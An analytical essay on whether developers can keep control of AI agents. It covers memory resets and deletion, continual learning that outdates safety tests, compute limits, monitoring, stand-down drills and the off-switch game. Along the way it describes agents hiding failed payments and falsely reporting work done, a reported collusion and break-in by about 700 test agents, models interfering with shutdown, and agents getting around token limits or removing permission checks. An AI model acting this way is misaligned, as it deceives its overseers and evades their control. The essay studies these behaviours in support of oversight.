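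One difficulty is that any staged test has to fit the agent's history. If a copied purchasing agent remembers ordering a desk, for example, the developer has to invent a delivery notice, a charge on the company's account and perhaps a complaint from the employee. The results also go out of date. A test of June's memory doesn't cover what the agent learns in July, and a developer with a million customers can't test a million memories every week. It could test a sample, if the customers keep their agents' memories where the developer can access them.

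### Clearing the agent does not clear the world

Clearing an agent's memory leaves its earlier work in place, as with the edited README, and later tasks may depend on that work. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which web agents worked through chains of tasks with no reset of the browser or the conversation. One chain asks the agent to create a label in Gmail, rename it and apply it to an email, so a mistake in the second step changes the third. Qwen-8B, a small model that the researchers had trained on a stronger model's examples, completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and under 7% of ten-step chains. These are ordinary errors rather than misbehaviour, but a misnamed label would still be in Gmail after somebody cleared the conversation.

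*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compares two streams of identical tasks, one in which the agent keeps its notes, skills and history and one in which the researchers clear them after every task. The environment persists in both streams, so a misaligned model that is about to lose its notes could leave something in the environment for a later run to find. The environments can also diverge as the agents act differently.

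Resetting the environment as well can be slow or impossible. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which describes training agents on phones, reports that a complete reset takes several minutes. The developers usually return the phone to the home screen instead and do a full reset only occasionally, so files and clipboard contents can carry over to the next episode. Even a complete reset of the phone can't remove a post that the agent made on social media.

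Where resets are possible, they may hurt performance less than expected. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five research agents that kept their state across a series of tasks with the same agents reset after each task. A quarter of the way to the deadline, the agents that kept their state were ahead by 24 points on average. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Memory mostly helped them reach a good answer sooner. That matters a great deal to a customer who pays by the hour, but a developer that wanted clean starts for safety would lose little quality in the final result.

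A reset can even help. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, cleared the agent's coding environment once during each task. Accuracy afterwards improved on tasks where the agent did badly without a reset, and fell on tasks where it did well. A plausible reason is that a reset removes wrong intermediate results along with right ones. But part of the pattern would probably have appeared even if the resets had done nothing, because the researchers sorted the tasks by their scores without a reset. Unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt, and unusually high ones tend to fall.

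### Overwriting old facts

An agent with months of memory also has to deal with facts that have changed. If it keeps every version, a search may return an old delivery address along with the new one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes agents that could not tell which of the conflicting values was current, so they averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one. Its provisional advice is to overwrite facts that get revised. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that a fixed rule for replacing old values reduced errors from outdated facts to nearly zero.

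But overwriting can remove things the agent still needs. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that rewrote their memory as they worked. When a site rejected an action, 26% of the runs still had the error message in memory at the second step, and fewer than 1% had it at the fifth. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their memory. An error message records something that happened, so it doesn't become outdated and need replacing the way an address can.

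How an agent updates its saved memory matters more when a developer may need to undo a mistake. *MoM* (2026) points out that if a wrong entry has overwritten a right one, nobody can recover the right one from memory. It proposes keeping old entries as history but leaving them out of what the agent normally consults. The developer can then restore an old entry, but also has another copy to find when a customer asks for information to be deleted.

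Correcting an agent's memory doesn't guarantee that it will act on the correction. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents agents that acted on an old version of a fact even though the update was in their context. Letting the model reason first didn't help in a 50-question test. It got 76% right with reasoning and 84% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping an explicit list of what was currently true did help.

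### Memory that people can read

Memory may also give developers a new form of control. If an agent keeps what it learns in text files, the developer can read them, correct them, or leave some of them out of the next context. Herd's agent that concluded AI agents were people would have had that conclusion in its notes, where a reviewer could find it. The conclusion would be much harder to find if the agent had learned it by changing its weights.

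There is some evidence that editing an agent's saved notes can change its later behavior. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes expressed the claim with more confidence than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agent relied on the claim less.

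When a note's effect isn't obvious from reading it, a developer can apply Pope's clean experiment to memory by running the next task many times with the note and many times without it. This works for one suspicious note, but some effects appear only when notes are combined, and an agent with 1,000 notes has 499,500 pairs to test. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give an example with two emails, each accurate and harmless alone, about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. An agent summarised them as a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

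#### Summaries

Reviewers can learn less from readable memory than they might expect, and this problem first appears when a model summarizes what it saves. In *StaleBench* (2026), one model condensed its memories into short biographies, such as a list of the companies a person had worked for and the dates. A smaller model kept briefer notes, averaging 59 characters per entry instead of 332. Another model answered 83% of questions correctly from the brief notes and 61% from the biographies. A reviewer could have read an entire biography and found every line accurate without predicting that it would lead to more mistakes.

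The order in which an agent combines its experiences can matter too. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing that order changed the agent's later behaviour. Each experience was valid, so checking every entry for truth would not have revealed the effect.

Using a model to check stored facts introduces its own errors. *StaleBench* also tested a system in which a model reviewed the five stored facts closest to each new one and decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. The model sometimes deleted unrelated facts, and for 13% of the facts in the test, later searches returned no version of the fact.

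#### Copies of deleted records

An agent may have used a record many times before somebody deletes it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measured how much deleted information could still be recovered. When the researchers deleted only the original record, the recovery score for its summary was about 0.2, no different from when they deleted nothing. Recovery fell to zero when they rewrote the summary from the remaining records, removed it, or replaced it with a marker noting the deletion. This worked on both models tested, so complete deletion is possible when the developer knows where all the copies are.

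Often there is no record of which memories came from a deleted one. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares an agent that never saw some information with one that saw it before it was deleted. Its remedy follows a complete record of which memories came from which, and the paper calls this an idealised upper bound. In the purchasing example, nobody had recorded that the summary came from the toner note. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends finding and invalidating everything derived from a deleted record, clearing it from caches, and rebuilding the rest from sources the agent is still allowed to use. Rebuilding works only if the developer kept those sources, because details the model left out of a summary can't be recovered from it.

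Procedures are harder to clean up because an agent can learn new ones from old ones. Lin and colleagues describe work by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which an agent learned skills, some of them harmful, over several rounds. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the performance the agent had lost. Removing everything descended from them recovered more, but not all of it, and assumed perfect knowledge of the descendants. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that forgetting should mean withdrawing a record's influence wherever it could affect a decision. This is the right standard for a developer that wants a clean start, but it is much harder to verify than the deletion of a file.

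#### Memory shared between agents

When agents share a memory, one agent can follow another's mistake as an instruction. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which a bias stored in shared records spread to agents that later used them. The researchers found no safe level of contamination. Undoing the effects of a bad record therefore requires deleting both the record and anything other agents saved based on it.

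Sharing a notebook also lets instances pass information to one another. Drexler's argument that collusion would be fragile relied partly on critics having no memory of earlier rounds, but critics that share a notebook do have such a memory. If there is a single readable notebook, the developer can at least check it in one place. This is harder when agents belong to different companies, because a developer can't inspect or correct notes that another company's agent has copied into its own store.

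#### State that only the model can use

Some systems save memory as numbers instead of text. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which stores what it learns by changing a matrix of numbers while the model's trained weights stay fixed. A developer couldn't correct a fact by editing a sentence, and would need to know which changes to the matrix stored it.

Systems can also save the intermediate results a model computes while reading, and these are not always as harmless as the brief cache described earlier. Lin and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026) on a system that reuses saved reasoning. The model sometimes made different decisions when it used the saved results than when it recomputed them from the same visible text. The saved results carried information from the context in which the model first produced them, so someone reading the text would not have seen everything that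 affected the decision.

Encrypted memory, like the compacted history in Codex, is less of a problem for the developer because whoever holds the key can read it. With a matrix or saved intermediate results, the developer has cruder options. It can delete them, withhold them, or make the model reread the original text, which takes extra computing. It can also use the paired test, running the agent with and without the saved state. This test shows whether the state changes what the agent does, but not what the agent has learned.

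## Whether control survives when a model keeps learning after release

Continual learning changes a model's weights, or an equivalent learned store, based on its experience in use. Notes and summaries do not change the weights, so a developer can clear them and still have the model it tested.

Suppose the purchasing agent has to learn that the office's new printer takes a different toner. In a file, this is one line that anybody can find, correct or delete. To store it in the weights, software runs the model on examples that contain the fact, measures the error, and moves each trainable weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

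$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta; D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $D$ the examples, $L$ the error and $\eta$ the step size. Learning one fact can change millions of weights by tiny amounts, and each of those weights also affects answers about other things. The developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see exactly what changed, but the result is a long list of small numbers, with nothing to identify the change as being about toner.

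Further training can suppress a fact, but that is less reliable than deleting a line. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues (2025) on models trained to forget something. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, could bring it back, even though the examples were only related to what the models had forgotten.

### Three ways to learn in use

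#### Test-time training

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single task. In the ARC benchmark, for example, a model must use a few pairs of coloured grids to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. For each puzzle, software rotates and flips the pairs to make extra examples, briefly trains the model on them, and then prompts it for the answer.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested continued learning on a model with about a billion weights. The model solved none of eight puzzles when given only the examples, and all eight after the best hand-designed training. The perfect score means little, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that this training could solve.

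Test-time training changes the model's weights during each task, but those changes disappear with the context, so the developer still starts every task from the original weights.

#### Training data that the model writes

Zweiger and colleagues also introduced SEAL, a method that makes lasting changes to a model. When a new passage arrives, the model writes notes listing the passage's implications. Software trains the model on these notes, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. In an earlier stage, the model learns to write better notes. It writes several sets for each passage, software trains a separate copy of the model on each set, and further training makes the model more likely to write the kind of notes that led to the best answers.

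SEAL leaves each original matrix of weights $W$ as it is and learns a small addition, called a low-rank adapter:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter contains about 131,000.

A model with 7 billion weights correctly answered 32.7% of questions about a passage before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage. Training on its own notes as well raised this to 39.7%, and to 47.0% once it had learned to write better notes. But when it trained on 200 passages together, the better notes added only 2.8 points instead of 7.3. When it learned passages one after another, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

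With SEAL, the developer can read the notes before they enter the weights, when they are easier to review than they will be afterwards. The developer may lose this opportunity in later systems. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself. In principle, this could be arbitrary code that also rewrites the software around the model. In the experiments, however, the model supplied only training data and a few settings, and a fixed program carried out the update.

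#### Updates on a schedule

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a model that updates its weights as it runs. The layers that normally hold long-term knowledge are divided into blocks that learn at different speeds. Block $\ell$ changes its weights once every $C_\ell$ tokens, using what it has processed since its last update. If one block has $C = 512$ and another has $C = 2{,}048$, then during a document of 100,000 tokens the first updates 195 times and the second 48 times. Because the token count triggers each update, nobody decides whether a particular passage is worth learning.

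In one experiment, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in the context. An ordinary model did reasonably well when it learned each language separately but much worse when it learned one after the other. A model with three extra levels of memory learned both in sequence almost as well as the ordinary model learned each one separately.

The team also trained a new design called Hope from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard model of the same size. But when the researchers hid an identifier in a text of 16,000 tokens, Hope found it 24.8% of the time and a standard model 40.8%. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) calls Hope a proof of concept, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

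How much control the developer loses depends on which version it uses. In one version, the faster blocks return to their starting values when their context ends. If a block keeps its updates instead, the next customer's task starts with weights that the last customer's task changed.

### What companies have deployed

Products that seem to learn from their users often do so without changing any weights. In 2025, after OpenAI improved ChatGPT's recall of past conversations, readers discussing *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* wondered whether the company was fine-tuning a model for each user. One reader concluded that ChatGPT was instead searching old conversations and writing a summary of the user, because its recall of other sessions was all-or-nothing and learning in the weights should have made it vaguer. That inference is reasonable, though it comes from someone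 outside OpenAI.

Shivam (2026), in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, describes a more recent example in which Microsoft's agent service analyses past runs and turns the successful ones into written procedures. Microsoft reports an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks.

Developers also update released models, sometimes without changing the name customers use to call them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An outsider can't tell whether new weights, new instructions or something else caused this, but the developer can, and it chose when to make the change. If a model kept learning after release, its ordinary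 work would cause such changes.

### Tests that expire

A safety test describes the weights that the developer tested. Small updates to those weights often have large or unrelated effects, so the results may soon stop being valid. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that ten deliberately harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary instruction data can weaken it by accident. Kaplan describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to claim, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. Such answers can be rare. When Dickson (2025) repeated the experiment on nine open models, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%.

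Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked them questions such as whether they would take resources their task didn't need. Harmful advice made both models more self-interested and more willing to help with dangerous requests, but one of them, which reasons before it answers, showed this change only when Kaplan turned its reasoning off. The change then grew with the share of harmful data. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful.

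This matters for run-time control because whoever runs a model often chooses how long it reasons. A developer could test an update at the normal setting, find nothing wrong, and release it to customers who use a lower setting to save money. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. His models were small and he caused the drift deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

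#### Two models that answer alike

Bakman and colleagues prove something stronger, which is that no test of a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after its next update. Different weights can compute the same function, as a model with only two weights shows:

$$f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$$

One copy of a model has weights 1 and 6, and another has weights 2 and 3. Each multiplies its input by the product of its weights, which is 6, so the two always give the same answer. After one training step of size 0.1 on an example where the right answer for $x = 1$ is 5, with half the squared error as the loss, the first copy returns about 2.4 for $x = 1$ and the second about 4.8.

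The proof extends this to networks with many weights and to answers the developer has forbidden. For any set of forbidden answers and any update, there can be a model that gives none of those answers before the update and some of them after a single step, even if the training example is harmless. The researchers also built language models that passed standard safety tests but failed them after one such update. Larger models could contain more of this hidden behaviour.

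The result shows what is possible in models that the researchers trained to behave this way. It does not show that ordinary models are likely to fail disastrously after one update. It also concerns predictions made before an update, and a developer can test the model again afterwards. But a regulator that tests a model once and approves it for a year would have no guarantee that the test results still held if the model kept learning.

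### Thirty thousand versions

Consider a company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and suppose each copy updates its weights every night from its own day's work. After 30 days, the company has produced

$$1{,}000 \times 30 = 30{,}000$$

new versions of the model. If the weights were frozen, there would still be just the one it released.

Testing the frozen model for behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs, and the company has to do this only once. Testing every new version as thoroughly would take 3 million runs a day, or 90 million over the month, and each result would apply to one copy for one day.

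Testing a sample of copies helps if the problem is common. If 5% of the copies have gone wrong in a way the tests can detect, checking 59 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one copy in 1,000 has gone wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including it.

The copies also diverge. A copy that spends a month chasing unpaid invoices gets different updates from one that answers questions about holidays, so a test of one is weaker evidence about the other. One benefit is that copies that have learned different things may be less likely to overlook the same flaw. But they still share most of what they learned in the original training, so the developer shouldn't count on a flaw from that training disappearing.

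Stopping a run also achieves less if the model keeps learning. Suppose a monitor halts an agent that has started hiding failed payments from its manager. If the model is frozen, the developer can discard the context and the agent's notes from that run. If the agent has been updating its weights every few minutes, what it learned about hiding payments may already be in them, and the next run will start from those weights.

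### Batching, detaching and separating updates

A developer can let a model keep learning without letting each change take effect immediately. It can collect a day's experience, train a copy of the model on it, test the copy, and release it only if it passes. If all 1,000 agents share one daily update, there are 30 new versions in a month, instead of 30,000 if each agent were updated separately.

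*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and offers a simple measure of change:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, refusing, asking a person, or authorising an action. If 30 of 2,000 fixed requests have a different type of outcome after an update, $D$ is 1.5%, and somebody can look at those 30. The change may be an improvement. The measure misses changes to an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

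A 1.5% change could also be noise. Kaplan cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) in which the same version of a model gave different answers to repeated questions between 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The company should therefore run the old version twice and measure how much the results differ. It should also compare each new version with the original as well as with yesterday's. An increase of 0.1 percentage points a day in how often the agent acts without approval would be hard to see overnight, but it would add up to three points in a month.

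Developers can also train the model to keep its old behaviour. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes adding a penalty for moving away from behaviour validated in earlier versions. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that several methods of this kind preserved safety behaviour in three models of 2 to 7 billion weights, even when some of the new training data was harmful. The most successful method stores earlier examples and mixes them into the new training data. These methods should make updates fail their tests less often, but the developer still has to run the tests.

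#### Learning that comes off

An adapter makes removal easier. Since the original $W$ is unchanged, the developer can drop $BA$ and run the model it first tested. In the example of the hidden payments, it could remove the morning's adapter along with the morning's notes. But it would also lose everything else in the adapter, because nobody can remove one thing the model learned and keep the rest. Smaller adapters, perhaps one for each week, would reduce the loss, but later ones would have been trained on top of earlier ones and might not work properly without them.

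Keeping one adapter for each customer limits how far a bad lesson can spread. A law firm's agent can't pass on a bad habit or a client's secret to a hospital's agent through the weights. But the hospital doesn't benefit from the firm's useful lessons, and each adapter has less experience to learn from. Serving also costs more, and storing and loading millions of adapters would be a real expense. One participant in the discussion of Herd's post argued that OpenAI wouldn't fine-tune for individual users because each adapted model would have to stay on the machine that trained it, leaving other machines idle. This seems too strong, since an adapter is a file that can be copied.

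If the 1,000 agents belong to 50 customers and each customer's adapter changes once a week, the choices look like this:

| Arrangement | New versions in 30 days | How far a bad lesson spreads | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0 | Nowhere through the weights | Lessons have to fit in notes or the context |
| Nightly update for each copy | 30,000 | One copy | Too many versions to test well |
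| One shared nightly update | 30 | Every copy | Lessons wait for testing, and customers' data mixes |
| Weekly adapter for each customer | 200 | One customer's agents | Slower learning, less data and more expensive serving |

Either of the last two is manageable, but only if the developer delays updates until it has tested them. A customer whose agent repeats the same mistake for days may prefer a competitor whose agent doesn't. Neither would help with the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which has to learn while it thinks. A developer could still test such an AI on copies that learn during the test, as Belrose proposed, but only with experiences that somebody had thought to include.

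### Improving without new weights

Agents can also get better by reusing records of their work. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-RSI*, present a Google system for problems that take an agent hundreds or thousands of attempts, such as making a piece of code run faster. A separate program, the exploration policy, decides which attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop. The system improves this program in three steps:

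1. The agent works on the problem, and the system saves every attempt, with its score, in a branching tree.
2. A model rewrites the policy several times. The system runs each new policy on the saved trees, where it can look up what happened after each choice without calling the agent again.
3. The policy with the best results on the saved trees directs the next round of real work, which produces another tree.

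Dream-RSI keeps the models and the scoring program fixed. On one task, it needed up to 162 times fewer agent calls than a rival system. A fairer comparison is with a version of Dream-RSI whose policy never changes. Compared with that version, Dream-RSI reached similar results with 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer attempts on two tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors, and on two others it produced code that ran 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast. It also improved an agent's harness, which raised the agent's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks by over 8 points. The researchers didn't repeat that search with a fixed policy because they estimated it would cost more than $100,000, so how much the replays contributed is unknown.

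This kind of learning has clear advantages for a developer that wants to keep control. It changes a program, which people can read, compare with the previous version and replace. The model's weights stay the same, so earlier tests of the model still apply to them. Those tests don't fully cover the new system, though, because a different program now determines what the model works on. The replays also cover only attempts the agent has already made, so a policy that does well on them may do badly on a new problem.

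Letting a model improve a harness needs more care, because the harness usually contains the permission checks. A search that rewards only higher scores could remove a check that slows the agent down. The developer can prevent this by keeping the checks in separate software that the search can't edit.

### Does much more capable AI need to change its weights?

People who think so say that a frozen model is missing something basic. Behrouz and colleagues, like Herd, compare current language models to people with amnesia. They want systems with no boundary between training and use. A participant in the discussion of Herd's post said the lack of lasting memory is probably the only obstacle to AI that could do a remote worker's whole job. In this participant's view, a released model can learn only what fits in its context, which is "way too weak to matter". Zweiger and colleagues give a different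 reason. They cite a projection that developers will have trained on all public human text by 2028, and expect progress to depend on models that generate useful training data for themselves. But models could do this before release, so it doesn't require a released model to keep changing.

Others expect much of this learning to come from saved records. Ding and colleagues say an agent can adapt over time "without retraining or weight updates" by accumulating and reusing experience. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case for notes and summaries. Herd himself includes searchable records, context management and fine-tuning among the memory systems that could support learning on the job, and thinks none of them needs a breakthrough.

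The SEAL experiments suggest that the answer differs between facts and skills. The model that scored 47.0% had to answer without the passage, but Zweiger and colleagues chose passages it could already understand when they were in its context. An agent with a searchable file could have looked up the answers, so this result gives little reason to store facts in weights. The ARC puzzles are better evidence for changing weights, because the small model had every example in its context and still solved nothing until its weights changed. But the puzzles were few and the model was small, so this is weak evidence about what a much larger model can learn from its context.

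A more useful experiment would give two copies of a capable model the same month of work, let one update its weights and the other keep notes, and then compare them on tasks neither had seen. If the copy with notes did nearly as well, developers could keep the weights frozen and lose little performance. If it did much worse on skills that nobody could write down, they would have a strong commercial reason to let the weights change.

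## Whether developers can limit and stop the agents they run

A model can act only while a computer runs it, whether or not its weights change. A developer that owns the computers can limit how much an agent does, even without knowing the agent's goal. The developer can also stop the agent, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and stopping it takes more than closing a program.

### Copies, speed, tokens and time

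Besides capping copies and tokens, a developer can limit an agent's speed, which restricts how much it does before anyone reacts, and the duration of a task, which cuts off any plan that takes longer than the task should. If a group of agents starts doing something harmful, the number of actions it takes before somebody stops it is

$$A = N\,r\,d$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $r$ is how many actions each takes per hour, and $d$ is the number of hours until the stop.

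Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures published by Anthropic, which show that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about 45 an hour per agent if both figures cover the same agents. If 1% of the agents shared a fault and the company needed a day to stop them, they would make $300 \times 45 \times 24 = 324{,}000$ decisions in that time. Halving the number of copies or their speed would halve the total. The developer can do either with a setting, long before anyone suspects a fault, whereas the time needed to stop the agents, $d$, depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault.

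An agent can delete a database with one command or run ten thousand commands that only read files, so the number of actions is a poor measure of harm. Limits on computing therefore help most against harm that takes a lot of work, such as searching a large system for security flaws.

An agent can also get around a token limit by saving notes between runs. Suppose its assigned task takes 40,000 tokens and hidden, unrelated work takes 200,000. A limit of 60,000 tokens per run leaves 20,000 spare, so the agent can't finish the hidden work in one run. If it can save its progress, it can finish in ten.

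Any fixed limit becomes less restrictive as models improve, because a better model gets more done within it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete 12-hour tasks and Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks of 16 hours or more. METR measures these tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model may finish them much faster. A two-hour limit therefore doesn't restrict a model to the amount of work a person could do in two hours.

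### Supervising 30,000 agents

If a person spent one minute checking each hour of an agent's work, 30,000 agents would require 500 reviewers around the clock. Filling those positions would take about 2,100 employees working 40-hour weeks, and they would have one minute to assess every 45 or so decisions.

Anthropic relies mostly on software to monitor its agents. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and blocks about one decision in 47,000. For a billion decisions a month, that is about 21,000 blocks. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

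These figures don't show how much the monitors miss. If one decision in a million were dangerous and the first monitor caught 99% of those, ten dangerous decisions would still get through in a month. A low rate of blocks could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor rarely detects it. The developer can find out which by planting actions it knows are dangerous and counting how many the monitor blocks.

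The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A company that wanted people to check everything could run only as many agents as its reviewers can cover. Fifty reviewers spending one minute on each hour of an agent's work could cover 3,000 agents, a tenth of the number Anthropic runs on that platform.

### What stopping an agent takes

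Cloudflare illustrates its platform with an agent that manages a project for weeks or months. The agent checks deadlines at nine every morning and gathers progress reports every half hour. It also responds to emails and to events on the code-sharing site GitHub, and hands work to sub-agents, each with its own context. Suppose the agent starts marking unfinished tasks as complete and telling clients the work is done, and its owner wants it to stop.

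An agent's owner can easily end its loop, after which the harness stops calling the model and the model makes no new decisions. But a request that has already reached another service may still go through. Work on Cloudflare's platform can also save checkpoints so that it can recover after a crash. This work could restart after the owner kills the process, so the owner has to cancel the work too.

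Next, the owner has to cancel both scheduled checks and close the addresses that receive emails and GitHub events. If the email address stays open, a client's thank-you email will restart the agent.

Sub-agents need the same treatment, because they have their own saved state and may keep working after the parent stops. If each agent can start five others, one parent can have $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$ descendants across three levels. The harness needs to record which agent started which. It also has to block new agents before it stops the existing ones, or a sub-agent might start a replacement.

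Revoking credentials is a useful backstop, because an agent without working passwords can do much less, even if the owner has overlooked a copy of it. But some services issue temporary passes that keep working until they expire, and an agent with enough access may have created accounts or copied keys that nobody has recorded. SANS, which trains security staff, asks organisations how long they would need to replace every credential, including those used by software, and when they last did so.

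None of this reverses what the agent has already done outside its own system. Somebody has to write to the clients, reopen the tasks and find out who acted on the false reports. An abrupt stop can also add to the damage, for example by leaving a records transfer half finished. For routine maintenance, the harness should let the current step finish before stopping the agent. If the owner suspects deliberate misbehaviour, it is better to cut off access first and repair the records later, because extra time helps an agent that is hiding something. The owner should also copy the logs and notes before deleting anything, since they may be the only evidence of what needs repair.

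### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that organisations rehearse stopping their agents. In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The article argues that an agent's agreement to stop means little if its tools still work. It also recommends that organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, withhold access from agents until they are sure the agents will stop.

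The article also says the drill must involve agents working as a team. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The article cites METR's investigation, which found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. A drill on one agent would not have shown whether the others could carry on without it.

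In a drill, testers might give a team a staged project with sub-agents, scheduled jobs and credentials created for the test, then order the team to stop it halfway through. The testers would try every credential, wait until after the next scheduled job was due, and record when any agent last acted. If 30 drills in a row succeed, the formula for repeated runs gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, provided the drills resemble real emergencies.

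A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less in a drill for stopping agents than in a test of the model's aims, because a cancelled password stops working whether or not the model suspects a drill. Awareness still matters for anything an agent might do in advance to survive a real stop, such as hiding a spare account, because a model that recognised the drill could avoid doing this during it.

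### The off-switch game

Stopping an agent is easier if the agent doesn't try to prevent it. In experiments, language models have sometimes interfered with a shutdown in order to finish a task, though how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. As with instrumental convergence, an agent can do this without a survival instinct, simply because its task is unfinished. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which an agent would prefer to leave its off switch alone.

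*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a robot's decision about whether to take an action as a game of incomplete information. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but chance determines how much the action is worth to her, and only she knows the result. The robot can act at once and bypass her, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also tell her what it plans and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

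Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. On average, acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$$

If the robot waits, an informed human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

With $U$ for the value of the action, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

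which is 4 in this example. The gain is never negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts someone who can ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

The robot benefits from waiting because the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act.

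The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table uses the same two values, +10 and −20, but varies the probability that the action is good. The last column shows how often the human can make the wrong choice, in either direction, before waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for an informed human | Gain | Error rate that cancels the gain |
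|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for the human, and it will bypass her if it calculates that she might make a mistake. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

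People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, the paper also considers a human who allows an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means worse judgement. In the first example, waiting is worth about 7.0 if $\beta$ is 5. If $\beta$ is 20, it is worth about 3.9, and the robot would rather act.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot very unsure of what people want, because it will then often propose the wrong action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. That number is very large for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

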